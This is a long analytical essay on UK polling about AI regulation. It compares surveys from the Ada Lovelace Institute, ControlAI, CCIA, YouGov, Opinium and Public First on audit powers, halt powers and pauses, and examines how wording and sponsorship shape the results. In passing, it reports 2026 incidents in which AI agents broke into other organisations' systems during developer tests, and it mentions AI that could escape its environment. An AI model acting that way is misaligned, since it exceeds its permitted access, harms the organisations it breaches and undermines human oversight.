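The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in late 2025 with a survey of 1,928 UK adults that asked only about regulation. The results came out in early December. Hersey (2025) noted in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that a day earlier the technology minister had effectively ruled out a broad AI bill for the foreseeable future.

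Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, presented the findings in an opinion article for Global Government Forum, in which she argues that AI should be "safe before sale". She describes the sample as nationally representative, a term pollsters use both for random samples and for online panels weighted to match the population.

| What people judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Independent regulation of AI | 89% important |
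| Power to halt the use and distribution of tools found to cause harm | 89% in favour |
| Power to remove harmful tools from public access | 85% in favour |
| Mandatory safety testing | 82% in favour |
| No rollout of AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down | 89% agree |
| Restricting or banning some uses on ethical or social grounds, despite economic benefit | Almost three-quarters agree |
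| Keeping up with other countries, even if this means lighter rules | 38% agree |

The figure of 89% appears three times in the table, for three different results, and accounts of the survey can easily confuse them. Parker's article reports the first as the share who say it is important that AI "is regulated independently", with just 1% saying it is not important at all. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports it as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. This is a stronger claim, because someone could want regulation to be independent of ministers and companies without having considered whether the regulator should be able to fine anyone or shut anything down.

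The results for particular powers are more useful because they help with a problem in Stone's survey. Many of his 78% might have wanted inspections and only tolerated the halt power that came with them. If so, testing would probably be more popular than halting when pollsters ask about each alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the reverse, with 89% for halting harmful tools and 82% for mandatory safety tests, a gap too large to be due to chance.

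The halt power here applies only to tools "found to cause harm", and few people would want to leave those on sale. Mandatory testing applies to every product it covers, including harmless ones, which some respondents may have thought excessive. The results therefore don't show that people generally prefer tougher powers. People seem to respond to how strong the reason for acting is as well as to how drastic the action is. A power to stop a model that has harmed nobody, because of a disputed test result, might get noticeably less than 89% support.

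Neither survey reports a result for a full audit power. The closest item in the 2024 survey is getting safety information from developers, which a company could satisfy by sending a report it had written itself, without letting anyone check it. The 2025 survey found 85% in favour of transparency about AI's costs to society and its effects on communities and the environment, but this concerns what companies publish. Of the two powers Stone combined, the halt power has direct support in at least one limited form, while support for the audit power has to be inferred from milder proposals.

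### When the statement mentions a cost

Three of the items in the table mention a drawback. Pollsters often add phrases such as "even if this slows things down" to find out whether people still support a proposal when they are told about the downside, and in the 2025 survey they mostly did. Each item still covers a single proposal, because people read one statement and said whether they agreed with it.

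Acquiescence can therefore raise the figures, but here its possible effect is limited. The statement about keeping up with other countries favours lighter rules, unlike the one about proving safety. Only 38% agreed with it, so at most 38% of respondents can have been agreeing with everything. Even if all of them were, 51 of the other 62 in every 100 respondents (82%) agreed that AI should not be rolled out before it is proved safe, a majority too large for politeness and inattention to explain.

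It is unclear what people took "proved to be safe" to mean. No developer can prove that a general-purpose chatbot is safe, and AISI tests for particular dangers without certifying that there are no others. Taken literally, the requirement would have kept ChatGPT off the market. Yet 59% of UK adults told a government survey that winter that they had used some form of generative AI in the previous three months. If 89% of the same population agree with the statement, at least 48% of adults both use these tools and endorse a rule that would have prevented their release. Most of them presumably believe that someone has already checked the tools, or take "proved" to mean something like "properly tested".

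On that looser reading, the statement would be a call for safety tests before release, and 82% supported mandatory testing. It is hard to imagine a rule against releasing unproven products without mandatory tests, so more people accepted the principle than the power needed to apply it. The difference between the two questions may be enough to explain this. Some people may also want products to be safe but prefer to leave that to companies.

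Support appears to be lower when a statement mentions economic benefits, but the figures are hard to compare. Almost three-quarters of people would limit or forbid some uses for ethical or social reasons despite their economic benefit, while 89% would delay products until they are safe. The two statements differ in the economic sacrifice involved, but also in the remedy (a restriction or ban rather than a delay) and the reason for it (ethics rather than safety), so the gap between the figures does not show that 15% of the public put growth first. Anyone who wants to ban even one application of AI can agree to limit or forbid "some uses", so it is a little surprising that about a quarter of people did not.

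The result on international competition is more informative because agreeing with the statement counts against strict rules. If people agreed with any statement that sounded sensible, far more than 38% should have agreed that Britain needs to keep up. But the other 62% includes people who were in the middle or had no opinion, as well as those who disagreed, so it does not show majority support for strict rules at the expense of competitiveness.

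Parker treats another trade-off less fairly. She writes that less than a quarter of people disagreed that the government should favour British AI companies, even if the country had to do without more powerful foreign products. She leaves out the share who agreed, which readers need because most people may have had no view either way. This trade-off matters for the halt power, which might also reduce Britain's access to some foreign models.

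More recent evidence suggests that support falls when people are asked about a general proposal to regulate companies closely. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey, published in May 2026, in which two-thirds of the public said AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slowed development. The trade-off is nearly the same as in the Ada Lovelace Institute's statement, but the majority is more than 20 points smaller. This is probably partly because "closely regulated" sounds like a burden on companies, while "proved to be safe" sounds like a benefit to the user. Two-thirds is still a comfortable majority, and 48% of the same public said they would rather avoid AI.

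### Accepting a power and preferring it

A question about a single proposal is a good measure of how much resistance a power would meet. If 88% call it important that regulators can stop a harmful product, then at most 12% do not, including people with no opinion. A minister who introduced such a power would face little public objection to the idea itself. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes a similar result from a separate study in spring 2024, in which more than four in five people in the UK favoured an independent authority for generative AI.

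These surveys are less informative for a minister who decides not to act, because someone who tells NatCen that a power to stop products is very important may still be satisfied with voluntary testing as long as it seems to work.

People can look much less cautious when a survey asks them to choose between two priorities. In 2024 the research company Public First, working with the Center for Data Innovation, asked over 2,000 UK adults to choose between being responsible and being fast. In ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), 43% put responsibility first and 39% put speed first. ITIF is an American think tank that usually argues against heavy regulation of technology, so it has its own reasons to publicise this result. The survey was also over a year older than the Ada Lovelace Institute's second one, and "responsible" is a vaguer and less urgent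 word than "safe". Even so, the gap between a 4-point lead and 89% agreement is a reason not to treat support for a single proposal as a preference for it over an alternative.

Stone's survey, however, asked people to choose between legal powers over AI and trusting companies, and 78% chose the powers. That is 10 points below the 88% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's first survey. Some drop is to be expected when people are given an alternative, although the surveys also differed in date, sample and the powers they described. The drop is close to the 11% in Stone's survey who were unsure. Most people who accept a power to stop harmful products may also prefer government powers to trusting companies, and most of the others may be unsure rather than siding with the companies. Only a survey that put both questions to the same people could confirm this.

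### What the government asks

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), since abolished, published its Public Engagement Survey, which asked about AI, on 16 July 2026. Between November 2025 and March 2026, DSIT (2026) wrote to 83,694 addresses chosen at random from the Royal Mail's list, inviting up to four people aged 16 or over at each address to take part online or on paper. After data quality checks, the sample was 30,698 people, more than ten times as many as in Stone's survey.

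The published key findings on AI cover whether people have heard of it (97% have), whether they use it, and what they see as its benefits and risks. The most common benefit was easier access to information or advice, at 47%, and 74% were concerned that AI might produce inaccurate information. These findings are useful to a department that wants more people to use AI, but they do not mention an audit or halt power, so ministers cannot learn from them whether the public wants a regulator to inspect or stop AI.

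Government research had come closer to the question a few years before. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, commissioned focus groups and a poll from the research company BritainThinks for the 2023 white paper that set out the Conservatives' approach. The research covered what people expected the government to do to keep them safe, but it concentrated on the principles of transparency, fairness and accountability. Almost everyone can agree that AI should be fair, but who may enforce this, and how, is disputed.

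Other official surveys have had different purposes. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) is the fourth wave of a tracker survey, and in its foreword the minister presents data and AI as a route to growth and better public services. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports research by the polling company Ipsos, supported by DSIT, into how people use AI in daily life and what skills they need.

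The Public Engagement Survey at least helps in judging other polls. It found that 95% of adults had used the internet in the previous three months, so online panels cannot reach about 5% of them. If those people were 20 points less favourable to a halt power than everyone else, leaving them out would inflate a national result by 1 point. The problem is much worse among people aged 85 or over, only 46% of whom were online. For national results, people who could join an online panel but choose not to are a far bigger worry than those who cannot.

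Only an estimated 21% of adults at the selected addresses responded to DSIT's survey, and they may be keener on technology than those who didn't. But the sample is large enough to reduce the margin of sampling error to about half a percentage point before weighting, and to give reliable results for small regions and the oldest adults. DSIT was collecting responses in the same winter that the Ada Lovelace Institute published its second survey and YouGov questioned people for Stone, while ministers were deciding whether to keep their promise of a law.

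## Polls commissioned by campaigners and by industry

Organisations that want to change AI policy also pay for polls, and their results can seem hard to reconcile. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI, paid for a January 2025 poll in which 87% of UK adults backed a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release, as Perrigo reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, paid for a poll about a year later in which a majority of voters said it would be concerning if the UK regulated AI more than other countries, according to its *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026).

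### The ControlAI poll of January 2025

YouGov questioned 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. That month Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to use AI to boost growth. The table gives the results from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025). ControlAI's summary gives only the share in favour of each measure, so "Everyone else" combines people who were opposed with those who were unsure.

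| Measure | Support | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | 87% | 13% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% | 18% |
| Holding companies accountable for harms from AI | 82% | 18% |
| Monitoring large clusters of computers | 76% | 24% |
| Ban on AI that could escape its environment | 75% | 25% |
| Making AISI a regulator | 74% | 26% |
| Preventing the quick development of superintelligence | 73% | 27% |
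| Licensing | 71% | 29% |
| Ban on AI that could improve itself | 63% | 37% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% | 40% |

These are descriptions of the measures, and the poll questions may have been worded rather differently. ControlAI describes the 87% as support for "a safety regime for AI development", whereas Perrigo describes it as support for a law requiring developers to prove safety before release. Routine inspections would count as a safety regime, but the law would keep a model off the market until its developer had proved it safe. Perrigo presents the 74% as support for Labour's election pledge to give AISI a basis in law and the powers of a regulator. If the question mentioned Labour, some people's answers partly reflected their views of the party.

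None of the ten measures is solely a power to halt AI systems. Licensing comes closest, since a regulator could stop a model by refusing its developer a licence. The least popular measure, a ban on smarter-than-human AI, goes further than a halt power because it rules out a whole class of systems before anyone has judged a particular one. At least 27% of adults wanted proof of safety but didn't back the ban, and some of them would presumably accept a smarter-than-human system if its developer could show it was safe.

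Some of the bans also sound more like bans on accidents than others do. An AI system that escapes is of little use to anyone, so banning one seems to give up nothing. Support was 15 points lower for banning a system smarter than any human, which might be dangerous but might also find new medicines.

None of the ten descriptions includes a drawback. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that Britain could avoid sweeping rules like the European Union's and adopt "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" for the most powerful models. If the rules affected only a few companies, a question about damage to the whole economy would misrepresent them, which is a reasonable defence of asking mainly about danger. It doesn't justify leaving out the benefits people might lose if Britain banned smarter-than-human systems. The results also don't show that the public shares Miotti's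 preference for narrow rules, since the 82% who wanted to hold companies accountable for harm may well have been thinking of every company that sells AI.

ControlAI released the poll days before an international AI summit in Paris, together with a statement from 16 British lawmakers calling for binding rules on superintelligent systems. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a broadly favourable analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, ControlAI has since led two debates in the House of Lords and the effort behind a cross-party Commons amendment in March 2026. The January 2025 poll, which ControlAI describes as its latest, was conducted well over a year before the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

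### The earlier reading from October 2023

YouGov had already polled the public for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. In ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 70% said the government should have the power to prohibit the release of AI models. This power to halt a release is closer to what MPs have since proposed than the power to withdraw a harmful product, which 88% called important in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey.

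Surprisingly, support for a halt power was 18 points lower in the poll by ControlAI, a campaign group, than in the survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute. Possible causes include the year between the surveys and their different answer scales. The questions also differed, because the Ada Lovelace Institute described a product that posed a risk of serious harm, while ControlAI set no such condition. Some people who would let officials withdraw a dangerous product may not want them to decide which models the public can have.

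ControlAI also published the share opposed to some measures in 2023. Some 74% of respondents agreed with requiring companies to register large training runs, 8% disagreed and 18% did not know. Similarly, 71% agreed with regulating the creation of models as well as their deployment, 9% disagreed and 20% did not know. If about 20% were also unsure about the ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2025, then roughly 20% opposed it, and supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one.

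ControlAI points out that people agreed with these technical proposals even though they could have answered "don't know". This is weak evidence of considered support. A respondent who has never heard of a training run can still think that registering one sounds sensible. Most of NatCen's respondents similarly gave a view on benefits software that was new to them. Still, the results vary enough to show that people weren't agreeing with everything. For example, only 5% opposed a ban on deepfakes, while 24% opposed slowing the increase in AI capabilities.

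Only 57% of respondents supported slowing AI, although 74% agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities. At least 17% therefore accepted this aim without supporting a slowdown, though it is hard to see how a government could achieve the aim without one. Slowing the whole field is closer to a pause than to a power to halt particular systems, and it had 13 points less support than a power to prohibit a model's release.

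The two ControlAI polls are weak evidence of how opinion changed between 2023 and 2025. In both, 60% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, but the 2023 poll asked about an international treaty and the 2025 poll asked about making the development of such systems illegal. A treaty could bind China and the United States as well as Britain, so people who worry about falling behind other countries have more reason to accept one than a British law. Support for a ban could therefore have risen even though the figures are identical.

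### The industry association's poll

The CCIA announced its results on 9 February 2026, while it was pressing ministers to change copyright law so that companies could train AI on online material. Freshwater Strategy (2026), which carried out the poll, gives the sample size, dates and method in a separate file of full results.

The CCIA press release gives no percentage for the majority who would find it concerning if Britain regulated AI more than other countries. The release adds that such regulation could slow innovation and lead companies, talent or investment to move elsewhere. Freshwater Strategy's one-sentence version of the finding omits this warning, and it is unclear whether respondents read it before answering or CCIA added it afterwards. If respondents read it, many may have been reacting to the possible loss of investment, and a majority would be unsurprising.

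The word "concerning" also makes this a weak test of opposition to new powers, because a person can find a policy's side effect concerning and still think the policy worthwhile. Respondents presumably also had different kinds of regulation in mind, and in a poll about copyright they may not have thought of safety at all.

Many of the other published findings are about what people gain from AI. Of the voters polled, 68% used AI assistants, and 72% of these users had benefited personally, most often by doing tasks more efficiently or saving time. Among users, 69% worried about being at a disadvantage if the tools were no longer available. The association calls this "a real risk" if Britain imposes stricter requirements than other countries, but that is its own prediction, and the users' worry does not show that they expect regulation to take the tools away.

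Freshwater Strategy says on its page that a majority of voters had this worry, but 69% of the 68% who use AI is only 47% of voters. The claim can be right only if the pollster also asked people who don't use AI and about one in ten of them were worried too. A reader who took the figure from the pollster's page could overstate how much of the public depends on these tools.

On copyright, net support for letting AI models learn from publicly available online content was +14 among the public and +37 among AI users. If those users are the same 68%, net support among everyone else was about −35 (0.68 × 37 − 0.32 × 35 ≈ 14). The association expects the case for friendlier rules to strengthen as more people use AI. If use rose to 80%, net support would reach about +23 if the new users adopted the views of existing ones, but would stay at +14 if they kept their old views. People who took up AI early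 probably liked it more to begin with, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys found that concern about AI rose between 2022 and 2024 even as chatbots spread.

Stone's *UK AI Compass* gives a very different impression of opinion on copyright, with 70% choosing the statement that creators must give permission and 17% choosing the alternative. The phrase "learn from" makes training sound like reading, and "permission" reminds people that somebody owns the work. Supporters of reform often compare AI training with human learning. Matthew Lesh, who runs Freshwater Strategy's British business, published a policy brief on AI and copyright with the think tank Onward two months before the poll's release. The summary in Freshwater Strategy's *UK AI at risk* (2025) likens AI training to the way people read and absorb earlier work. The wording of the poll's questions suits this argument, though that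 doesn't show that Lesh wrote them.

The association has a serious reason to ask about other countries, because AI companies can choose where to work. *UK AI at risk* gives the example of Stability AI, a British company that trains its models entirely abroad. Matthew Sinclair, who heads the association's London office, argues that reform would only match the flexibility available in other major economies. Ministers need to know how voters would react if stricter rules drove companies away, and pollsters can't find that out by asking only whether AI should be safe.

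The association also argues that making companies share sensitive information would aggravate people's worries about privacy and security. Such worries are poor evidence of opposition to audits. A person who has them might oppose audits because an inspector's copy of a company's records could be stolen, but might also support audits so that an inspector can check what the company does with private data.

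### Why both results can be accurate

If 87% of the public want developers to prove that AI is safe, and more than half would be concerned if Britain regulated AI more than other countries, then more than 37% must hold both views. The views are compatible, since these people may want strict rules and hope that other countries adopt them too, or want strict rules for a few dangerous systems and lighter ones for everything else.

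Britain could also adopt audit and halt powers without regulating more than everyone else. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and make developers restrict or withdraw them. A voter who wants Britain to have similar powers but not go beyond its neighbours could honestly give both sponsors the answers they hoped for.

ITIF reports that in a 2024 survey of UK adults, 70% favoured holding AI companies legally accountable for negative outcomes, while 56% thought policymakers should move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. At least 26% therefore held both views. A campaigner could accurately publish only the first figure and a trade association only the second, but readers would be misled if they assumed that either figure summed up the public's attitude to regulation.

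### What published tables let a reader check

Good polling tables include the exact wording of each question, all the answer options, and the number of people who answered. These details can settle several uncertainties about these two polls, such as whether the CCIA's question mentioned lost investment and whether ControlAI's named the Labour Party. Tables also separate people who opposed a measure from those who were unsure. For example, they can show whether most of the 40% who did not back a ban on smarter-than-human AI were against it or had no opinion.

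The order of the questions may also affect the answers. In ControlAI's poll, just 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. If that question came first, it may have reminded respondents of their distrust just before they judged the policies. Conversely, someone who has just listed ways AI saves time may worry more about rules that could restrict it.

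Notes on method help readers judge a poll's sample. For example, Walkden's *New Polling for Google UK* (2026), which covers another industry-sponsored poll, gives the dates and sizes of two online surveys and links to the tables. The research company Public First carried out both surveys for Google in spring 2026, the larger with 5,583 adults. It weighted the answers by age and gender, region and social grade. That list does not include education or past vote, so a sample with too many graduates might still make the public look keener on AI than it is.

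King's College London's *AI and the future of work*, a survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, was weighted more thoroughly. The weighting also covered education, past votes and how much attention people pay to politics, which matters because people who join online panels tend to follow politics more closely than average. Verian (2026) recruited the panel for its AI poll from a controlled sample of postal addresses. The company acknowledges that a short, web-only survey is much more limited than a typical social research study, but thinks the sample suffers only modestly.

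Public First and YouGov belong to the British Polling Council, which requires its members to publish the question wording and tables behind results that become public. This makes it hard for a sponsor to misquote a poll without anyone noticing. But the tables don't show which questions the sponsor considered but didn't ask.

### What a reputable pollster cannot correct

A good pollster can find a sample that resembles the public, reject plainly misleading wording and count the answers honestly. YouGov's reputation is therefore a good reason to believe that about 87% of adults would have supported ControlAI's proposal as worded. But it doesn't show that the proposal included everything a voter would want to know, because the client usually decides what the poll is about and may prefer a fair question about danger to an equally fair one about cost.

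The effect of sponsorship on poll results is hard to measure because sponsors rarely ask the same questions, and their polls usually differ in framing, sampling method and timing. Survey results depend heavily on all three, according to *What does the public think about AI*, a research overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The polls can be roughly compared on legal responsibility for harm. Support for holding companies liable or accountable was 79% in ControlAI's 2023 poll, 70% in the 2024 survey publicised by ITIF, and 82% in ControlAI's 2025 poll. The gap of 9 to 12 points is too large to be due to chance, and a steady trend can't explain the dip in 2024. The sponsors' choice of words is one plausible cause, though different polling companies also ran the surveys. The sponsor less enthusiastic about regulation still found a large majority for making companies answer for the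 harm they cause.

ControlAI's results on safety testing are also close to those of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found 82% support for mandatory testing in late 2025, the same as ControlAI had found in January. Support for keeping AI off the market until it is proved safe was 2 points higher in the institute's survey than in ControlAI's, even though the institute's statement mentioned that this might slow things down. So unusually slanted wording does not seem to have inflated ControlAI's majorities on these questions. But the institute also favours stronger regulation, and it too asked about each proposal separately.

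ITPro reported that two-thirds of respondents in the King's College London survey wanted close regulation even if it slowed development. They had already accepted one of the effects that the industry association warns about, but slower development is easier to accept in a survey than the loss of a local employer.

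## Polls taken after the AI incidents of 2026

Every survey described so far took place before July 2026, when the public learned that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Warnings from inside the industry followed in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said developers there believed AI could wipe out humanity, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Umfrage*, a German news report. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI called for slower development. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the radio station LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

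In British polls taken after these events, most people wanted more regulation and about half wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI. The results are much weaker evidence of opinion on the halt power that MPs have since proposed, because none of the questions was about such a power. They are also poor evidence that the events changed people's minds, because pollsters had asked different questions before.

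### Who is to blame, and what would prevent a repeat

In August, YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility when an AI system gets into other organisations' computers during testing. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems were breached. The remaining 14% didn't know. People over 65 were somewhat more likely to blame the individuals (21%), but every age group put the AI company first.

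Relatively few respondents blamed ministers, even though ministers had promised a law and not passed one. But respondents could name only one party, so someone who held the company most responsible may also have thought that the government should have been supervising it.

YouGov also asked what rules should be in place to prevent such incidents. Of those polled, 64% supported legal liability for damage caused by AI, 61% stricter government regulation of testing, 42% independent auditing before deployment, and 24% industry self-regulation and voluntary codes. These figures add up to 191%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer.

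Respondents could tick both a strict law and voluntary codes, so the 24% and the 61% may overlap. Someone might choose both because a law takes years to pass and they want companies to behave well in the meantime. At most 24% wanted only self-regulation, and the true figure could be far lower. The 76% who did not tick voluntary codes did not necessarily object to them.

The gap between the two answers is more informative. Anyone who ticked both regulation and self-regulation counts once towards each total, so they cancel out when we subtract one from the other. People who ticked only regulation must therefore have outnumbered those who ticked only self-regulation by 37 percentage points (61 − 24). YouGov is right that the public favours outside enforcement, but this lead is not comparable with the +68 in Stone's survey, where respondents had to take a side or say they were unsure.

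The most popular measure, legal liability, would let a company whose systems had been breached claim damages afterwards, but it would not let anyone stop a dangerous test. Stricter regulation of testing is closer to what the Commons business committee proposed in November, a regulator that could temporarily stop a risky test. But YouGov's respondents could also have had in mind a rule that companies must keep experimental agents off the open internet, which would be stricter regulation without any power to halt tests.

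The break-ins are a good argument for powers that apply before release. They happened during tests, before there was a product on sale, so a regulator that could only withdraw harmful products from sale could not have used that power. The 88% support found by the Ada Lovelace Institute was for this kind of limited power.

Independent auditing is the closest of YouGov's four measures to an audit power, although a company can also hire an outside auditor voluntarily. In the poll, 42% chose it, compared with the 82% who had backed mandatory safety testing in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey the previous year. The format probably explains much of the difference, because measures on a list usually get less support than measures put to people one at a time. Some who chose stricter government regulation may also have assumed that it included audits.

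### About half want a pause

Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September, soon after the warnings. Respondents chose between the view that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, and the view that development should continue because it would bring "significant benefits". In Britain 51% chose the pause, the highest share among the six countries, according to the Romanian account in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Germany had the lowest share, at 45%.

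Between 30% and 40% of adults in each country wanted development to continue. In Britain 51% wanted a pause, a lead of between 11 and 21 points. The margin of error was about 2 points, so the true share of the British public who wanted a pause might be slightly less than half.

The lead is fairly impressive because Public First, unlike Stone, told people they would be giving up significant benefits. But the statement for a pause combined two ideas. Someone who finds today's chatbots good enough might have chosen it without worrying much about risk, and someone who is frightened of AI but hopes it will cure cancer would have struggled to choose.

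Public First also found that 53% of British respondents would accept slower progress on AI than other countries for the sake of safety, even if Britain might lose a technological advantage. This was a better test than the CCIA's question about regulating AI more than other countries, because respondents had to weigh safety against the possible loss of that advantage.

Respondents seem to have taken the warnings seriously. Almost two-thirds of British adults saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. Public First asked people in six countries whether staff at AI laboratories believed their own warnings or were promoting their products, and in all six, people leaned towards thinking them sincere. Donald Trump, by contrast, had called the warnings a hoax, and the head of one AI firm thought a lot of the talk about AI hacking that summer was marketing.

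The polling company Opinium asked UK adults similar questions for LBC in September. It found that 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, while the other 25% were content with the current amount or had no view. It also found that 37% wanted to pause work on the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted to stop it altogether. If those were two answers to one question, as LBC's report implies, 55% wanted at least a pause. That is close to Public First's 51%, although the two polls worded their questions quite differently.

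Only a third of that 55% wanted development to end permanently. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), a sociologist's reading of a nine-country survey, concludes that the public wants "rules, not bans", although 46% of Britons in the survey said AI was already harming society. Americans gave similar answers in a poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* that September. Most doubted that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, and many wanted government restrictions and slower development, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. One reason they gave for not stopping was competition with China, which may concern British voters less.

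Support for a pause depends heavily on the reason given for it. Over almost the same days as the Politico poll, YouGov asked 2,161 German voters about a temporary pause if experts seriously doubted that anyone could control the risks. Sonntagsblatt reports that 64% were in favour and 20% against. That support is 19 points higher than Public First found in Germany, where people had to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing. British support probably also varies with the question, so the British figure of 51% is best treated as support for a pause as that poll described it.

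### Wanting the power to stop a system without wanting a pause

A person can easily want the government to have the power to halt AI systems without wanting a pause. A pause applies to every developer of more powerful systems, including the careful ones, even if no one has shown that any particular model is dangerous.

A nurse who uses a chatbot at work and expects the next generation of AI to be better at reading scans might want the state to be able to shut down an agent that breaks into other people's computers, but be annoyed by a general pause. Her brother might want all the leading countries to agree on a pause, but not trust a British minister to decide which company may release a product. Both views are reasonable, but a poll on a pause would count only the brother as a supporter of tough action.

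Opinium's figures are indirect evidence that at least some people hold views like the nurse's. 69% of adults want more regulation and 55% want to pause or stop development, so at least 14% want more regulation but neither a pause nor a stop. The group may well be larger, since some who favour a pause may not have asked for more regulation. The evidence is only indirect because "more regulation", like the "strong laws" in Stone's survey, need not include a power to halt AI systems.

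Stone's survey allows a rougher estimate. If support for the audit and halt powers was still 78% in September, when 51% chose a pause, then at least 27% of the public wanted the powers without choosing the pause. The 51% figure therefore probably understates support for the committee's bill by a wide margin. The 60% who had earlier backed a ban on smarter-than-human AI were judging a third policy, which would let work on other systems continue.

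But a pause would be hard to run without these powers. The 37% in Opinium's poll wanted to wait "until stronger safeguards are in place", and someone has to decide when that is. If the companies decide, the pause is a form of voluntary safety management, and the first company to declare itself safe gets a head start. If a regulator decides, it needs an audit power to check the safeguards and a halt power to stop a company that resumes early. Many of these respondents were therefore in effect asking for both powers, though probably few thought of it that way.

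California is better placed than Britain to control the leading AI developers because much of the industry is based there. Digi24 reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies in September to examine whether the most advanced models should have a compulsory "off switch". Such a switch would make it technically possible to shut a model down, but someone would still need the legal authority to order its use.

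### Fear and everyday use

LBC led its report with the finding that nearly a quarter of adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Among 18-to-34-year-olds, the figure was about a third. Most of those who had changed their use had cut down rather than stopped. Priya Minhas, an associate director at Opinium, took this as a sign that the debate was "cutting through" to what people do as well as what they think.

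If she is right, this is better evidence of alarm than most of the policy questions, because giving up a useful tool is a sacrifice, unlike agreeing that there should be more regulation. But many people were already cutting down. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported on 10 July that 42% deliberately limited their use, largely because of worries about privacy and security. Some of LBC's quarter may have been using AI less for months, and credited the warnings when a pollster mentioned them. The warnings also don't seem to have put most users off. YouGov's October article *Britons are concerned about AI* says that half the public still use AI every week.

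Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American organisation, said the Politico poll showed a classic technology panic, in which people feel few harmful effects today but fear many tomorrow. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. He expects people who have heard frightening stories and seen few of the benefits to lose their fear as they gain experience.

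A YouGov survey gives this some support. In TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, published on 2 October, 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, which was worse than the figure for arms manufacturers (52%) and better than the one for social media companies (64%). Opinion varied a great deal with use:

| How often people use AI | Unfavourable opinion of AI companies |
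|---|---|
| Daily | 34% |
| Weekly | 52% |
| Less often | 55% |
| Used to, but stopped | 69% |
| Never | 76% |

Daily users were the only group in which more people were favourable (41%) than unfavourable. But this could be because people who dislike AI companies avoid their products, in which case persuading them to try a chatbot might not improve their opinion. Former users are also hard for Chilson to explain, since they have tried AI and are nearly as hostile as those who never have.

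The trend over time is a bigger problem for his argument. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Millions of people started using chatbots over roughly the same period. Experience may still win some of them over, but so far the public as a whole has become less keen on AI as AI has become more familiar.

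### Whether the events changed opinion

Comparing polls on AI policy from before and after the summer of 2026 can be badly misleading, because the available polls asked different questions. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the September warnings, claims in its title that worry is growing. However, a person can become more frightened of AI without becoming more confident that a regulator would help.

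In a YouGov poll of 1,287 adults in December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. The table lists this and two other earlier results alongside the closest results from after the incidents, with the conclusion a careless reader might draw.

| Before | After | Careless conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 75% concerned that AI could threaten humanity (December 2025) | Almost two-thirds see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (September 2026) | Fear has fallen |
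| Two-thirds want AI companies closely regulated, even if this slows development (April 2026) | 69% want more regulation of AI (September 2026) | Support for regulation has barely moved |
| 10% prefer to trust companies to manage safety voluntarily (December 2025) | 24% favour industry self-regulation (August 2026) | Faith in the companies has more than doubled |

Differences between the questions explain the results better than a change in public opinion does. "Pose a threat" is milder than "destroy humanity", and it is easier to tick self-regulation as one answer among several than to choose it over government powers. The public is very unlikely to have become less afraid of AI and more trusting of the companies in a year when the companies' agents broke into other people's systems.

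Although Opinium carried out both polls in the middle row, they don't reliably show how opinion changed, because their questions differed. The first ran from 16 to 22 April, according to King's College London, five months before the one for LBC. The April question mentioned slower development as a drawback, while the one for LBC asked people to compare the regulation they wanted with the regulation they thought existed. Someone who wrongly believes that Britain already has a strict AI law could want close regulation and see no need for more. Between April and September, opinion could therefore have changed by much more than the 2 or 3 points in the table, or not at all.

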